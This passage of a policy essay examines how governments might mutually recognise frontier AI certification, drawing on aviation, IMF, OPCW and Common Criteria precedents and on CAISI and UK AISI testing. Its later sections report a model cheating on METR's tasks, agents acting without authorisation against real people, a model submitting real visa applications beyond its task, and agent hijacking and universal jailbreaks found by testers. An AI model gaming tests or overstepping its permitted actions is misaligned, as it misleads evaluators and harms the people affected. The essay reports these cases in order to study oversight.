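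Europe's regulator did its own analysis and test flights before clearing the MAX to fly again on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Unlike the FAA, it let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred the aircraft from some high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on a more reliable sensor system. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with the MAX until January 2023.

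European regulators could insist on these terms because Boeing needed European customers and because Europe, the home of Airbus, has many engineers who can judge a flight-control system. Few governments have both that leverage over frontier AI developers and the experts to judge their models. The late change to MCAS is probably the most useful warning for AI, because it happened in a slow, heavily regulated industry, and AI developers change a model's safeguards and tools far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft's design.

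### Lending and the price of a vote

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions, such as reducing a deficit before the next instalment. The United States and a few other rich countries hold the largest shares and dominate its decisions. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013) asked whether these shareholders soften the conditions for countries whose votes they want on the UN Security Council. A borrower may care far more about its loan than about a resolution on a distant war, so both sides could gain from exchanging votes for softer conditions.

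The effects of a country's politics are usually hard to separate from those of its economic trouble. Temporary seats on the Security Council help to separate them. Regions fill many of these seats by taking turns, terms last two years, and only about a fifth of elections are competitive, so when a country gets a seat has little to do with how badly it needs a loan. Dreher and his colleagues matched the seats with IMF records of 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. They compared each country's time on the Council with its time off it, and controlled for debts, reserves, recent elections, loan size and American aid.

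Council members faced an average of 6.6 conditions, compared with 8.3 for other countries. After the adjustments, the difference was about two and a half conditions, or roughly 30%. The fullest version of the model gives 33 to 39%, an oddly narrow range for a study that reports significance only at the 10% level across all its versions. The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The effect also concerns only the number of conditions. The range of policy areas they covered did not reliably shrink, and the data could not show how harsh each condition was. Council members even had more conditions on the public sector, perhaps because governments can more easily fudge compliance there. *Global Horse Trading*, an earlier study by the same three economists (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008), covered 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members were also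 more likely to have an IMF programme at all.

Kenya fits the pattern. Its 1996 programme averaged two conditions a quarter, compared with between 3.75 and 5.25 for its programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003. On the Council in 1997 and 1998, it voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions, and those three countries disagreed with each other on the remaining one. But Kenya had signed its programme in March 1996, seven months before it won the seat, so any favour must have come either in expectation of the seat or through later changes to the conditions.

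In 1991, when Zimbabwe was not negotiating with the IMF, it voted against an American-backed resolution on Iraq's treatment of the Kurds. In 1992, during negotiations with the IMF, it voted with the United States on two resolutions about Iraq, reportedly after threats of extra IMF conditions. The IMF required only two policy changes before paying Zimbabwe's first instalment, compared with an average of about eight. John Bolton, then the State Department official responsible for international organisations, later told the researchers that the United States had applied political pressure over important resolutions, though he did not recall using the IMF to do it.

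Nothing inside the IMF seems to have prevented these trades. Researchers could detect them because the fund, which had once kept its agreements secret for years, began posting nearly all of them online in 1999 and later shared its database. Publication would help with AI too, but a pattern would take longer to emerge. Dreher and his colleagues had 314 arrangements to compare. A testing body that ruled on twenty models a year would need more than fifteen years to reach that number, and the tests would have changed several times by then.

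At the IMF, the powerful states gave leniency in return for votes. On an AI panel, the United States would more likely want leniency for its own developers, and would have to offer something else in return, such as an easier IMF loan. Favours are easy to hide in IMF loans because there is no correct number of conditions. A panel with a published threshold would find it harder to explain why it had passed a model like Heron at 14% and failed a rival at 12%, unless the results were classified.

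### Weapons inspection and the dismissal of José Bustani

Ten years after the votes on Iraq, Bolton, by then an under secretary of state, helped remove the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and inspects their chemical plants. It is a closer parallel to a multilateral AI evaluator than the IMF is, because its inspectors need access to places that member states control. Its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, won a second term by acclamation in May 2000, with American support, but less than two years later the United States wanted him removed. *To Ousted Boss, Arms Watchdog Was Seen as an Obstacle in Iraq* (Simons, 2013) quotes Bustani on a visit from Bolton: "He told me I had 24 hours to resign."

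Bustani refused. In March 2002 the United States put a motion of no confidence to the organisation's 41-member Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained, leaving it well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The figures for both votes come from the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, which settled the dispute over his dismissal in 2003.

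The abstentions decided the outcome. The special session also required a two-thirds majority, but only of the states that voted for or against. Bustani therefore lost heavily, although fewer than half of the 98 participating delegations had voted to remove him. The failed Council motion would have passed under the same rule, with 17 of the 22 votes cast for or against. Under the Council's rule, which counts all members, the dismissal would have needed the support of 97 of the 145 member states. In a letter to foreign ministers, reprinted in OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) of 17 April, Bustani had warned that abstaining would help the motion.

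Many of the abstainers probably wanted to avoid choosing between Bustani and the United States, the organisation's largest contributor, which paid 22% of the budget. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) cites an OPCW official who said that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations*, an official from a country that abstained called it blackmail. The same article quotes a senior American official who was confident, now that Bustani was gone, that the United States would soon pay the remaining half of its 2002 contribution.

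That half came to about six million euros. In his speech to the delegates, Bustani asked whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap" (Acronym Institute, *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, 2002). The other members could have replaced the money between them, but each could also hope that another would stand up to Washington.

The American case against Bustani concerned management. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American representative, Mahley (2002), accused him of running a deficit, ruining staff morale and failing to give the Council clear financial information. Washington also objected to his attempt to remove his Australian deputy, and claimed that he had threatened punitive inspections of five governments that had criticised him. Britain's ambassador and other large contributors had already protested to Bustani in February 2001 about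 cuts to inspections, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 2002). Mahley also quoted a private document in which Bustani apparently offered to let Washington choose his next deputy if it dropped the special session. If the quotation is fair, he was willing to bargain over the independence he was publicly defending.

Bustani said his real offence was treating all members alike. He wanted inspectors to have the same access in every country, including the United States, and he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Membership would have opened Iraq to OPCW inspections a year before the American-led invasion. The United States listed his efforts over Iraq among its complaints, arguing that weapons inspections there were a matter for the UN Security Council.

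The audit office of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the OPCW's finances that autumn. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) partly supports each side. The OPCW had overestimated its income in every budget since 1997, ran a deficit of more than $2.8 million in 2000, and completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. But governments that paid late had made the shortage worse, and the United States alone owed more than $1.4 million for past inspections. The auditors had set out to review the management as a whole, but both the OPCW and the State Department limited their access. The poor finances do not explain the hurry to remove Bustani, or why the United States rejected his offer of an independent investigation. On balance, his independence seems to have mattered at least as much as his financial management.

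The OPCW's own legal adviser concluded in March 2002 that members could not remove a director-general mid-term, according to the organisation's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) of 21 April. In July 2003 the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. The judges rejected the OPCW's argument that the decision was political and so outside the tribunal's powers, and found that Bustani had been given vague reasons and no impartial hearing. They awarded him his salary to the end of his term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in office for about a year.

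In the Administrative Tribunal's view, a fixed term protects an official's independence only if the governments that made the appointment cannot end it whenever they like. The founding treaty of an AI testing body could require an independent hearing before a dismissal and a majority of all members to approve it. Those rules would have kept Bustani in office. Funding is a smaller problem than access to American models, because willing governments could cover a missing contribution, as they could have in 2002.

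### IT security and certificates that cross borders

Countries can also cooperate without creating an organisation that a large member might bully. In IT security, they have long accepted one another's certificates. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor states what the product is supposed to protect and against what kind of attack, then pays a licensed laboratory to check those claims. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept these certificates, though only some issue them. The United States and most large European countries belong, but China does not.

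Evaluations come in seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. At EAL2 the laboratory mostly tests the product against a basic description of its design. At EAL4 it also examines some of the source code and how the vendor controls the product's development. From 2000 the members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. In September 2014 a new version of the arrangement lowered this limit to EAL2 for most products. Recognition above EAL2 requires the product to follow a collaborative protection profile, a set of security requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies write together for one type of product.

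The members narrowed recognition mainly because certificates at the same level had not meant the same thing. Vendors could choose what to claim, and laboratories in different countries could do different amounts of work before awarding EAL4. In 2002, for example, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but many buyers were about to connect their machines to the internet, where those assumptions did not hold. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and vendors sometimes had a newer version on sale by the time the certificate arrived.

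Most of the pressure was commercial and favoured approval. A vendor could choose both the laboratory and the country, and a laboratory known to be strict would lose customers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry about the same arrangement in AI evaluation. The members' main safeguard was to inspect one another's certification authorities periodically. These inspections could catch an incompetent authority, but they did little to stop vendors from defining an easy test. The joint profiles deal with this more directly, because a vendor gains less by shopping around when every laboratory has to run the same tests.

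Governments that wanted to recognise each other's AI certificates would need something similar. For hacking, a joint profile might specify the practice network, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Heron's 14% would then mean the same thing in London and Washington. But writing a profile can take years even for firewalls, which change slowly, so a profile for AI agents could be out of date before the members finished it.

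The 2014 reform also showed the limits of trust between governments. They still accepted one another's shallow evaluations but stopped accepting most of the deeper ones, except where they had first agreed on every test. A smaller group of European countries kept a separate agreement for higher levels, which suggests that deeper recognition is easier among close partners. The most important tests of frontier models are deep ones, done with safeguards removed and sometimes with classified knowledge of weapons. Tests for the dangers that governments worry about most are therefore likely to be the last they accept from one another.

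## What government testing of frontier models has found so far

Mutual recognition works only if two competent teams testing the same product usually reach the same verdict. Governments have been testing frontier models since late 2023, long enough to give some idea of whether this holds for AI. Their testers have been good at finding particular flaws and reasonably good at ranking models, but weaker at determining whether a model is above or below a fixed limit, which certification requires.

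### CAISI's agreements and capacity

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed the office in 2025. It later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

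Experts from other agencies can join these tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. Under the mandate described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, while the NSA and other agencies run the classified cyber benchmark.

A commerce secretary gave CAISI its present role, and another could take it away because no statute establishes the office. Its budget of $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each if it spent nothing on computing. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, staff have left and the office had no permanent director in November 2026, after the administration dismissed one within days and his successor resigned. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers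 to give the office more money and support.

Even a small office can find serious flaws. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST uncovered two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said CAISI's testers combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and, in about half of their attempts, could take control of the computer session ChatGPT Agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

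CAISI also helps to build tests. In October 2026, it worked with the data company Scale AI to produce DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a certifier using DualChem would rely on a test from a firm partly owned by a developer.

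### UK AISI and the joint tests of 2024

UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, including GPT-5. OpenAI said in the safety report released with GPT-5 in August 2025 that the British testers had found several ways around the model's refusals. One of them got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching it at the time. UK AISI says it found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new universal jailbreaks (prompts that unlock many kinds of forbidden answer at once).

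Findings of successful attacks are solid because the developer can repeat the attack and see that it works. A certifier usually needs evidence that no such attack exists, which takes many failed attempts to build up. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so 100 failed attempts by a tester with two weeks may be weak evidence of what a determined group could do in a year.

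The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, concluded in 2024 that evaluations are useful for exploring a model but cannot by themselves establish that the model, or a product built on it, is safe. It wanted UK AISI to have legal powers to demand access and block releases, but the government has not granted them.

In 2024 the American and British offices also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The difference is four challenges, which is small enough to be due to chance. The two governments published their findings on both models, although both came from American companies.

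By 2026 the tests themselves had become risky. During a routine cyber evaluation, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity and confirming containment before agents go back to work. A certifier would need to be good at containment as well as measurement to test the most capable models thoroughly.

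### Joint exercises between governments

The international network of institutes has tried to find out what happens when several governments test the same model. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the British science ministry's release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the members now focus on the science of measurement.

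The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot exercise in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta with published weights. The teams tested its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up when summarising a text, and its performance in several languages. They used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, then debugged code together and compared their methods. The network presented its findings more as lessons about method and process than about the model. That was sensible for a pilot, but a certifier cannot learn from the findings how often two governments would disagree about whether a model passes.

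Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, whose results were published in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The exercise tested how well two models followed safety rules in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the marking varied too, because the teams used an AI model to grade many of the answers and human reviewers did not always agree with it. Poor translations and vague marking instructions caused some of the problems.

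The same nine members are listed for the third exercise, published in July 2025, which moved on to AI agents. The tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is on neither list, although most of the models a shared body would want to test are American. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published a document on best practice.

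Some disagreement would remain even if every team used identical methods. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 14%, above the limit of 10%, and two honest teams each make 100 attempts. Each team has about a 16% chance of seeing ten successes or fewer and passing the model, so the two would reach different verdicts about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 attempts each, they would almost never disagree. Governments can therefore nearly eliminate this kind of error by funding more attempts. Differences in translation, marking and software are harder to remove, because more attempts only repeat them.

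### How a scoring rule can decide the verdict

In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was about to release. The 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

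GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this rule gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them removed the data from several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

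If a law had barred the release of models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under the other two. Each rule can reasonably be defended. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. A certifier worried about hacking might well count it as success, since exploiting a flaw in the test is some evidence of hacking ability. An official under political pressure could therefore pick whichever rule gave the desired verdict and defend it honestly. Fixing the rule before the test would prevent this, but in this case it would have committed the official to a number that METR did not trust. Like METR, a certifier would need to be free to say that it had no reliable answer, and it would also need a clear rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.

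METR (2026) also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. A government certifier would need the same access without giving the developer a veto over its findings.

Testers have similar discretion over computing budgets. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that tests with small computing budgets can underestimate what a model can do, because it may succeed only after a long run that uses a lot of computing power. Cutting the budget could therefore help a model pass even if the testers met every deadline.

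Testers also choose how much of an agent's behavior to examine. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted by La Nación, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether it booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake made along the way. There is not yet a standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI's first report, published on 30 September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model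 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

Eric Hartford, who writes about open-source AI, called the report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, partly because it gave no evidence of backdoors or spyware. The lack of such evidence does not weaken the main security findings, which were about how easily attackers could manipulate the models. He has a better case that the presentation was political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the testing body, introduced the results by announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted.

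Some of the comparisons also favoured the American side. The claim that an American model did similar work for 35% less rested on one chosen model, GPT-5 mini, and CAISI acknowledged the limits of the pairing, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. That may matter to users, but it gives a certifier little evidence of whether a model is dangerous. The results can depend heavily on the language of the question. In a later test, CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

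In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

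CAISI estimated all the model abilities (θ) and task difficulties (δ) together from the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek would solve it half the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. The table shows the results behind the last comparison.

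| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
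| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |

DeepSeek led narrowly on four of the nine benchmarks. Most of its deficit comes from hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so outsiders cannot rerun it. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. A critic could reasonably say that the eight-month estimate depends on a few tests that are hard to check.

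CAISI has a good reply to the charge that it was biased against DeepSeek. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers cannot train a model on a private test. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. The same report found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a favorable result that makes bias less likely.

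CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more even-handed still. It called GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable model with published weights at its release in June. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the model succeeded. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended wording, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without it. However, the model did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

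In the report's safeguard tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters switched on. This comparison is fair for a company that downloads a Chinese model to run itself, but CAISI acknowledges that it may be unfair to the versions that Chinese developers run on their own servers.

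British results offer a partial check on CAISI's findings. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two agencies' estimates for hacking are therefore similar, and the larger figure of eight months came from a wider mix of subjects. UK AISI is not fully independent of CAISI, since they work closely and jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, but Britain has no leading developer of its own to protect.

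### What the reports leave open about independence

CAISI's work on Chinese models is better evidence of its competence than of its independence, because the White House had asked it to look for weaknesses in them and it usually found some. Stronger evidence of independence would be publishing a damaging finding about a popular American model shortly before release, over the objections of the developer and the commerce secretary. CAISI may well have made damaging findings about American models in its 40 or more evaluations, and OpenAI's repairs suggest that it tells developers about serious flaws. But the detailed reports it has published since 2025 have mostly been about Chinese models, so outsiders cannot tell whether it judges American ones as strictly.

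CAISI's other duties give it reasons to be lenient. Its mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. The FAA similarly had to promote aviation as well as regulate it, until Congress removed the promotion duty in 1996.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The GLM-5.2 report came out afterwards (it is dated 8 July but quotes the developer's market value on 17 July), so any ban either had exceptions or did not yet cover Chinese models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials in June asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for exposing DeepSeek's security flaws. CAISI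 might have had less support in Congress if it had published a harsh report on an American model.

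## The American executive's voluntary review

CAISI publishes little about the American models it tests, and even less is public about classified American testing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts the NSA in charge of that classified testing. The three-page order mostly concerns the defence of computer networks, and only its third section deals with testing models before release.

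### What the order provides

If Heron's maker decides to take part, it can ask the government, while Heron is still in development, whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies then measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether Heron is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has a say in designing the process but is not listed among those the director consults about the decision.

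If Heron is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, which the company and officials choose together, might be software firms that need to fix flaws before attackers find them, or operators of critical infrastructure. The order also asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models.

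Models do not pass or fail Heron. A high score on the benchmark only brings a model into the scheme, and the company still decides whether to release it. The order sets no standard for safeguards. It does not cover biological weapons or AI agents that escape during testing, and it gives officials no instructions if they find something alarming during the review. The 30-day review period is a maximum, so officials could finish with a favoured company's model in two days and keep another's for the full 30.

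Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so Heron's maker could not rely on it in court to challenge a designation it thought wrong.

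An earlier draft would have given the government more time by asking developers to submit models, also voluntarily, up to 90 days before public release, according to Antena 3's *Donald Trump pregătește o lovitură pentru giganții tech*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

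The cut from 90 to 30 days may be smaller than it looks, because the draft counted back from public release and the final order counts back from release to partners. If Heron's partners had the model for 60 days before the public did, the government could still see it 90 days before public release. Without a partner stage, the government would lose two months. Executives had a reasonable case against 90 days, since developers replace their models every few months. But if the reports are right, a few phone calls changed the terms for every later model, much as Stigler's theory would predict.

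### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working procedure, or framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and it is unclear whether the White House has released it since.

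The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which draws on Axios's sources, reports leaked details of the framework. The framework applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Models under review stay in secure environments, and the developer's own staff face limits on using them during the 30 days. Those limits could hinder a company that relies on its newest model for research.

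If the leak is accurate, the exemption for open models is odd, because a check before release matters most when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterward. UK AISI found a small gap between open and closed models at hacking, so the public could soon download models with abilities like those the NSA had reviewed. Officials could reply that a voluntary American scheme was never likely to cover the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models.

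Critics dislike the missing criteria and the secrecy. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the order a step in the right direction but complained that it did not specify what makes a model "covered". Constantin (2026) argues in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that a hidden threshold can work as a gate that nobody can challenge. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also helps the large companies that have read the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also commented on the draft. Start-ups can ask the government about their own models, but they cannot plan around a threshold they have not seen.

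There are good reasons to classify some of this. As with any private benchmark, secrecy stops developers from training on the tests or training a model to fail them deliberately. A list of the attacks that most worry the NSA might help foreign hackers and reveal weaknesses in American networks. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons were also behind the reported instruction that CAISI stop publishing. The administration also wanted speed. In the order, it promises to deploy the best technology "rapidly" and to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". A public consultation would probably have taken much longer than 60 days.

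These reasons do not justify keeping the whole document secret. A hacker would learn little from the procedure for submitting a model, the timetable for each stage or the rules for choosing partners. One official said the White House would not necessarily publish even the unclassified parts, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. The need for speed might excuse the lack of consultation in July, but the administration could have published those parts after meeting its deadline.

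As a result, outsiders can check very little. They can read the order, and a company may tell them that it submitted a model. But the government has no duty to publish its results, and companies need not say whether they took part. Suppose the NSA designates Heron as covered and finds a rival's model just below the threshold. The reason may be that Heron is better at hacking, or that the rival has more political influence in Washington. UK AISI could test both models and find that the rival's was stronger, but outsiders could detect favouritism from this only if somebody disclosed the designations.

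The White House could make such checks possible without releasing test questions. For each model, it could publish when the review began and ended, whether the NSA designated the model, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. It could name the partners after the public release, when thieves would have less reason to target them. If it gave Congress the threshold before each test, it would find it harder to change it for one company. After a few dozen models, researchers could look for favouritism, as Dreher and his colleagues did with IMF loans.

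### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Trump called the principles "morally binding", but signing was voluntary.

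The accord goes further than the executive order in one way, by covering whether models behave as people intend as well as how well they can hack. Its value depends largely on the auditors. NPR found that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. Companies can also shop around for a lenient auditor, as they can under the Common Criteria. Even a strict auditor may not learn enough. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings that produced them.

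On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (RedState, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026), so its recommendations could extend government review well beyond hacking. The members are senior political figures, and Clayton oversees the NSA as intelligence director. If the Force gained a role in individual releases, judgments about them would be made closer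 to the president.

The Force acted first on incidents. Anthropic had told the government about a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. The Force responded that developers must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned in a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force said that reporting was not optional, but its statement set no penalty for failing to report, as the Polish broadcaster RMF24 points out in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski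 wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued about a week later, lists ten voluntary practices, including "Notify Government". The administration was thus describing the same report as both an obligation and a voluntary practice. The Force has asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting.

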